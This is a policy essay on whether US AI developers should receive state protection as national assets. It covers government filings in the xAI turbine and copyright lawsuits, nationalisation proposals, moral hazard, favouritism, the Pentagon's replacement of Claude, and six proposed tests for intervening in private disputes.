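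The White House framework also asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Depending on the wording, this could block some private lawsuits unrelated to copyright, such as state-law claims by victims of fraud or other crimes. The framework would keep states' general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, so courts would have to decide which suits those laws still allowed.

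Members of Congress have proposed laws that would help copyright owners more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies for training AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent. The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch and colleagues, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of a broader AI bill two days before the White House published its framework. The draft mostly follows the framework's priorities but differs notably on copyright and developers' liability, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. None of these proposals appears to have become law, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

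## Should AI developers be treated as national assets?

A national asset is a company whose survival or control the state treats as its own interest, whether or not the state owns a share. No American law gives AI developers this status. But officials come close to claiming it when they tell one judge that a lawsuit over gas turbines endangers the country and another that strict copyright rules would weaken the armed forces. Whether they are right depends partly on general ideas about fairness and public power, and partly on whether the country could easily replace the developer, which evidence from late 2026 can test.

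### The case for protecting developers

The parties to a lawsuit have little reason to care how the result affects anyone else. A plaintiff who asks a judge to shut down a service may be unaffected when millions of customers lose it, and the threat may even bring a larger settlement. One argument for intervention is that somebody should speak for those customers, and the government is in a position to do so. The Justice Department makes this argument against the NAACP in Mississippi. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) quotes a September motion accusing the NAACP of "threatening national, economic, and energy security" by trying to shut down xAI's power plant.

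But judges already have to consider the public interest before they grant an injunction, so the department could present the harm to outsiders without ending the lawsuit. In October Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, estimated that the turbines could emit more than 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, over twice its earlier figures. If officials count the harm a shutdown would do to outsiders, they should also count the harm the turbines do to people who live near the plant.

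The armed forces' reliance on AI is a more concrete reason to protect these developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. By March 2026 the department was using AI to help target weapons, plan operations and handle classified material, Reuters reported in a story carried by Air Force Times (2026). If a court order interrupted this work during a war, people could die before an appeals court could act.

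However, the department decides how dependent it becomes on any one company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the department keeps several suppliers ready, it has less reason to interfere when someone sues one of them.

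Competition with China is another argument for treating AI developers as national assets. An American developer that loses six months to an injunction cannot recover that time, even if it wins its appeal. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought government backstops seemed "the natural endpoint" of treating the race with China as existential. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, replies that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. It adds that people who assume it does come to see any restraint on a company as unpatriotic.

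The argument about China is also too broad. Taxes, wages and building permits all slow a developer down, and few people would exempt OpenAI from them. A government using this argument in court should have to show that the particular order would make the country lose its lead. As long as several American developers are close to the frontier, an order against one of them would probably let another American company take the lead before a Chinese one could.

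### Public ownership is a different argument

Some people think AI is too powerful to leave to private companies. They often use the same language about national importance as the Justice Department's filings, but they want the state to replace the owners, whereas the filings would leave the owners richer.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman found that readers easily confuse the two positions. His column of 30 October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left with oligarchs. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. One told him that France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answered that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees control of AI as a question of sovereignty and thinks the government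 could use the Defense Production Act to take control.

The Act would probably not be enough, because its power to requisition property has lapsed. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) found it unclear whether the Act could support even the narrower demand that Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. Ackerman would almost certainly need a new law, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took, which would be extremely expensive at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

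The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders avoid most of this cost by waiting for the companies to fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the business may never be sustainably profitable. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. If investors give up, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company in two:

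- The researchers and product developers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress.
- The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that taxpayers should own the industry if they rescue it.

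If AI models are as interchangeable as Schneier and Sanders believe, the public would not lose much when one company collapsed, which weakens their case for rescuing it. Albergotti sees a benefit when a technology company fails, because its staff move to other firms. Schneier and Sanders's best answer is that a public laboratory could do things private ones have little incentive to do, such as refusing advertisers' money and making its work open. That is a good reason to fund public AI, but the government could also start a new laboratory and hire the people who had lost their jobs. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

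Public ownership would also change private disputes in ways its supporters might not like. Schneier and Sanders want public models to use only "appropriately licensed data", which would give authors much of what they are demanding from OpenAI. But if a government agency copied books without permission, section 1498 would limit the authors to compensation. The Clean Air Act also lets the president exempt federal facilities from some of its requirements, a year at a time, if he finds that doing so is in the paramount national interest, so the NAACP might have an even harder time against a government-owned data centre than against xAI.

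Citizen suits are one way the public can hold a company accountable, so the belief that AI should be accountable to the public is a weak reason to protect developers from lawsuits.

### What protection costs other people

After Judge Brown refused to dismiss the Southaven suit, Abre' Conner of the NAACP said that "the law applies to everyone, including the federal government", according to Earthjustice. Equal treatment is clearest when a court decides who broke the law. A small factory and a famous AI developer should need the same permits for the same turbines. Equal treatment is harder to apply to remedies, because judges have always considered the consequences of an injunction, and shutting down a hospital's only power supply does more harm than shutting down a casino's. A supporter of equal treatment can accept different remedies, but should object when the government tries to prevent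 a ruling on who broke the law.

Plaintiffs bear much of the loss when the government weakens their claims. In the earlier settlement example, a government filing saved the developer $2.4 billion and cost the plaintiff the same amount. Authors could still be paid later, but no payment would undo the effects of polluted air that people had already breathed. Investors could also lose money. SpaceX, xAI's owner, sold shares to the public in 2026. If shareholders sued it over misleading statements and the government argued that a large award would endanger Grok, pension funds could end up paying to protect a military supplier. The government could reply that some plaintiffs lose only leverage they should never have had, as Justice Kennedy argued about patent injunctions. That may be fair to a company that buys patents to collect fees, but much less so to people who live near a power plant.

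Protection could also make developers more reckless, even if the government spends no money on it. People take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by running turbines without waiting for permits. It sees a 40% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $1.5 billion, so its expected loss is $600 million and it waits. If it expects the government to step in and halve that chance, its expected loss falls to $300 million and it goes ahead.

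The best evidence about moral hazard comes from banks. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006. To estimate the effect of bailout expectations, it used regional political conditions that affected the chance of a bailout but not a bank's underlying risk. A large rise in bailout expectations (two standard deviations) increased a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. The effect may not be the same size for AI developers, partly because deposit insurance already protects many of a bank's creditors.

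AI companies have some reason to expect help. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" and then withdrew the remark. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that a bailout has already begun, citing tax credits, faster permits for data centres and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant for Microsoft. "Bailout" is too strong a word for these measures, since the government gives similar help to industries in no danger of collapse. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, denied that any bailout was coming. Even if he was right, the Justice Department's support in court could encourage developers to take risks, because they may care more about avoiding a shutdown than about being rescued after bankruptcy.

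People might also stop bringing lawsuits that would expose unsafe conduct. A plaintiff can force a company to hand over documents that it would never publish. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) that Musk's trial gave an "uncensored view" of the forces shaping AI, even though Musk lost. Many injury lawyers are paid a share of the winnings. A lawyer who sees a 30% chance of winning $60 million, and would keep a third, has an expected fee of $6 million, so a case that costs $4 million is worth taking. If the government seems likely to end 40% of such cases, the expected fee falls to $3.6 million and the lawyer turns the client away.

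Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. The NAACP has continued its case despite the government's opposition, but its lawyers at Earthjustice do not charge their clients, so the case is little evidence of what plaintiffs who depend on a commercial lawyer would do.

### Favouritism and presidential power

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, warned in June 2026 that government ownership would encourage AI companies to compete for officials' favour. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter asked to deal with the board's problems, concluded that it had become so protective of existing airlines that the only solution was to abolish it. Thierer was also concerned about measures short of full nationalisation, and noted that the Trump administration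 had taken shares or golden shares in about a dozen companies in a year.

Schneier and Sanders usually disagree with Thierer about public ownership, but they share this concern. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they argue that AI companies would give up shares because they expected favourable policies worth more than the shares in return.

The government's treatment of Anthropic and xAI shows how favouritism could work but does not prove that it happened. The Defense Department supplied evidence to protect xAI from a lawsuit and excluded Anthropic from military contracts, a decision that the D.C. Circuit upheld, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). One innocent explanation is that Anthropic refused the department's contract terms. But Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports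 that OpenAI first accepted those terms and then, after public criticism, added the same kind of limits on surveillance that Anthropic had wanted. The department did not exclude OpenAI. The two sets of limits may have differed in important details, but the department should have to explain the difference if it wants people to believe it treats suppliers equally.

Sacks worries most about giving the government control over what AI models tell people. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports Sacks's warning that a "Central Government AI" could watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer likewise fears that officials would use their power over developers to punish unpopular ideas.

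Senator Bernie Sanders sees the same power as an advantage, because publicly owned shares would let the government block decisions that harm Americans. A few chief executives already make decisions that affect more than a billion users, and Sacks's alternative leaves them in charge. But whether Sanders's plan protects the public depends on who controls the government. A public AI agency would be safer if its managers had fixed terms, published any instructions they received from officials, and could not choose which opinions a model expressed.

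Sacks was talking about ownership, but a milder version of the danger exists whenever a president can rescue or punish a developer. A company that needs the Justice Department's help in court has good reason to avoid offending the president. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned the D.C. Circuit that its Anthropic ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's report of 21 October 2026. It would be most worrying if a president could both exclude companies that refused his terms and protect the others from their neighbours.

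### Could another developer take over?

A developer is irreplaceable only if other companies' models cannot do the same work, or if customers could not switch to them in time. Schneier and Sanders think the best models largely perform alike. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the leader changes every month, and perhaps every week. If so, a company that looks irreplaceable when a lawsuit begins may have several equally capable competitors by the time a judge rules.

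One way to judge the gap between two models is to convert it into time. Suppose the best score on a capability test rises by 12 points a year, and the second-best developer's model is four points behind the leader's. A customer who had to switch to it would lose about four months of progress.

Models with similar test scores can differ in practical work. In March an IT contractor who works with the armed forces called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, according to Air Force Times. An agency would have to run its own tests to know whether one model was a good substitute for another. An official who tells a court that no substitute exists should have to prove it, because the official can run those tests and the plaintiff usually can't.

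Models with downloadable weights are another option. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading companies. An agency that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if a court shuts down the company that made it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that businesses are also becoming more interested in these models, partly because they want more control.

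The Defense Department's removal of Claude is unusually good evidence of how long switching takes. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks, and the department had built it into many other systems. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude there, told Scientific American that replacing the model was simple. Most of the work was getting security approvals, rebuilding the software around it and retraining users. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

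Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, predicted in Air Force Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, but the department allowed six. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to Michael, and Palantir's targeting system, Maven, had switched months earlier. 정 (2026), citing a BBC story in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reported that the department finished by early October, about seven months after it excluded Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI website.

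After the switch, some staff went back to doing tasks by hand in Excel, and developers lost automated tools they had built with Claude. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to call the change a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That comparison doesn't show that Claude was a better model, because GenAI.mil also lacked features such as the ability to build agents.

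The armed forces could therefore replace even a deeply embedded model in months. A judge can allow for that delay by postponing an injunction for seven months or exempting military use in the meantime. This makes it hard to call Grok irreplaceable, since two other models already have the same clearance. The government also weakened its own position when it excluded Anthropic, because each supplier it removes makes it more dependent on the others.

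### When one company's loss becomes a national loss

A developer can lose a great deal without the country losing much. Suppose American developers together supply 100 units of computing to their customers, and a judge shuts down a company that supplies 20. If the other companies have 10 units to spare, they can immediately take over half of its business. The country is then short only 10 units, and that shortage shrinks as competitors expand. If defence agencies were using two of the 20 units, the government could move its work to another supplier, using a priority order if necessary, and would lose only the cost and delay of switching.

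The effect on the national supply differs greatly between the disputes:

| Possible court order | Who loses directly | Effect on the national supply of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Undo OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI's investors and staff | Small at first, larger if the company cannot raise money |
| Shut down the Southaven turbines | xAI and Grok's users | Some computing lost until xAI finds other power |
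| Stop one developer using a stolen trade secret | That developer | Probably small, since competitors could continue |
| Require licences for all training data | Every developer that needs them | Potentially large, depending on the price and on whether existing models must be withdrawn |

On these grounds, the government has a better reason to comment on copyright than to protect xAI's turbines, because a rule against unlicensed training would affect most of the companies that might otherwise replace OpenAI. But if developers could afford the licences, even at a high price, their models would keep running and the money would move from investors to authors. The national harm therefore depends on the price of the licences, which the copyright brief leaves out.

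Sacks argued in 2025 that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is a strong argument against rescuing a single company, but the five are not fully independent. Krishnamurthy points out that OpenAI delivers its models mainly through Microsoft, which has invested about $13 billion in it. Amazon has committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic and is its main cloud supplier, and Google also provides Anthropic with money and technology. A court order against a large cloud company could affect several developers at once. A government that wanted to protect the national supply of AI might therefore have a stronger case for intervening in a dispute over shared computing than in one over any single developer's model.

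### Whether state-backed companies perform better

A national champion is a company that a government supports to help it compete with foreign rivals. Economists have studied several kinds of support, but none of the studies below concerns help in a private lawsuit.

State ownership has a fairly poor record in ordinary commercial industries. Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh (1994), in *The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms*, compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after their governments sold shares to the public. Average profit rose from 5.5% of sales to 8%, and sales per employee increased. Governments may have sold their most promising companies first, and some of the companies faced new competition at the same time, so ownership may explain only part of the improvement.

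Subsidies have produced mixed results. *Picking winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2023) examined companies listed on China's stock markets from 2007 to 2018 and found that subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, whose relative productivity then fell further. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2015) used data on China's medium-sized and large industrial companies from 1998 to 2007. It found that support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive industries or when officials spread it across many companies. This finding is probably the most useful one for AI, because it suggests that a government should support competition among developers rather than choose one.

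South Korea provides the best evidence for state support. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the heavy and chemical industries that the government promoted from 1973 to 1979 with other manufacturing industries. The promoted industries grew more and became stronger exporters, and the benefits lasted after the policy ended. But South Korea was trying to catch up in these industries, whereas American AI developers already lead. The study also measures the success of whole industries, so it cannot justify protecting a particular company from its creditors or neighbours.

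Political connections seem to lead governments to make worse choices about which companies to bail out. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) matched 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries with similar unconnected ones. Governments bailed out 11.3% of the connected companies and 4.4% of the others between 1997 and 2002. Among the bailed-out companies, the connected ones performed worse both at the time of the bailout and afterwards. The study cannot rule out every hidden difference between the companies, but it gives some support to Thierer's fear that officials rescue their friends.

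### Six tests for a justified intervention

A government could reduce the risk of favouritism by applying the same tests before intervening in any private dispute. The six tests below draw on existing law, including the rules for injunctions and the compensation available to patent and copyright owners under section 1498. Applying them to the Southaven motion and the New York copyright brief gives quite different results.

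| Test | Southaven motion | Copyright brief |
|---|---|---|
| **Need:** would the order interrupt a specific public function? | Partly. The military uses Grok, but the department named no operation that depends on the turbines | Not shown. The department named no government system that would stop |
| **No substitute:** could another supplier take over in time? | Probably, since two other models have the same clearance | Harder, because a ruling could affect most developers |
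| **Narrowness:** is there a less drastic way to prevent the harm? | Failed. The department tried to end the whole case | Mostly passed. The brief covered training and left out piracy and the models' answers |
| **Compensation:** does the losing side receive something in return? | Nothing for the neighbours | Nothing for authors |
| **Public reasons:** can the other side see and answer the evidence? | Largely passed, since the main declaration is public | Partly. The arguments are public but contain little evidence |
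| **Equal use:** would any company in the same position get the same help? | Unknown, because no similar case has tested it | Mostly passed, since the argument applies to every developer |

Officials would sometimes have good reason to fail one of these tests. For example, they might need to keep some evidence secret, but they could still give the judge all of it and the other side a summary. Failing the test of need or narrowness is more serious. If no public function is at risk, the government has no special reason to intervene, and if postponing an injunction would protect the function, the government has no reason to end the lawsuit.

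Compensation is the test governments are least likely to accept. It should cover the harm that continues because of the intervention, but need not cover everything the plaintiff could have demanded under threat of a shutdown. The developer should normally pay, since it keeps the profits. In Southaven, for instance, xAI could install pollution controls and pay for independent air monitoring while the turbines ran. The Treasury should contribute only for the part of the service the government itself needs.

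It is difficult to tell from a single case whether the government treats AI developers equally, because officials can point to some feature of any dispute to explain different treatment. The Justice Department could make comparison easier by publishing every request for help from an AI developer, along with the department's answer. If Anthropic then asked for the protection that xAI had received and the department refused, Anthropic and the public could compare the department's reasons in the two cases.
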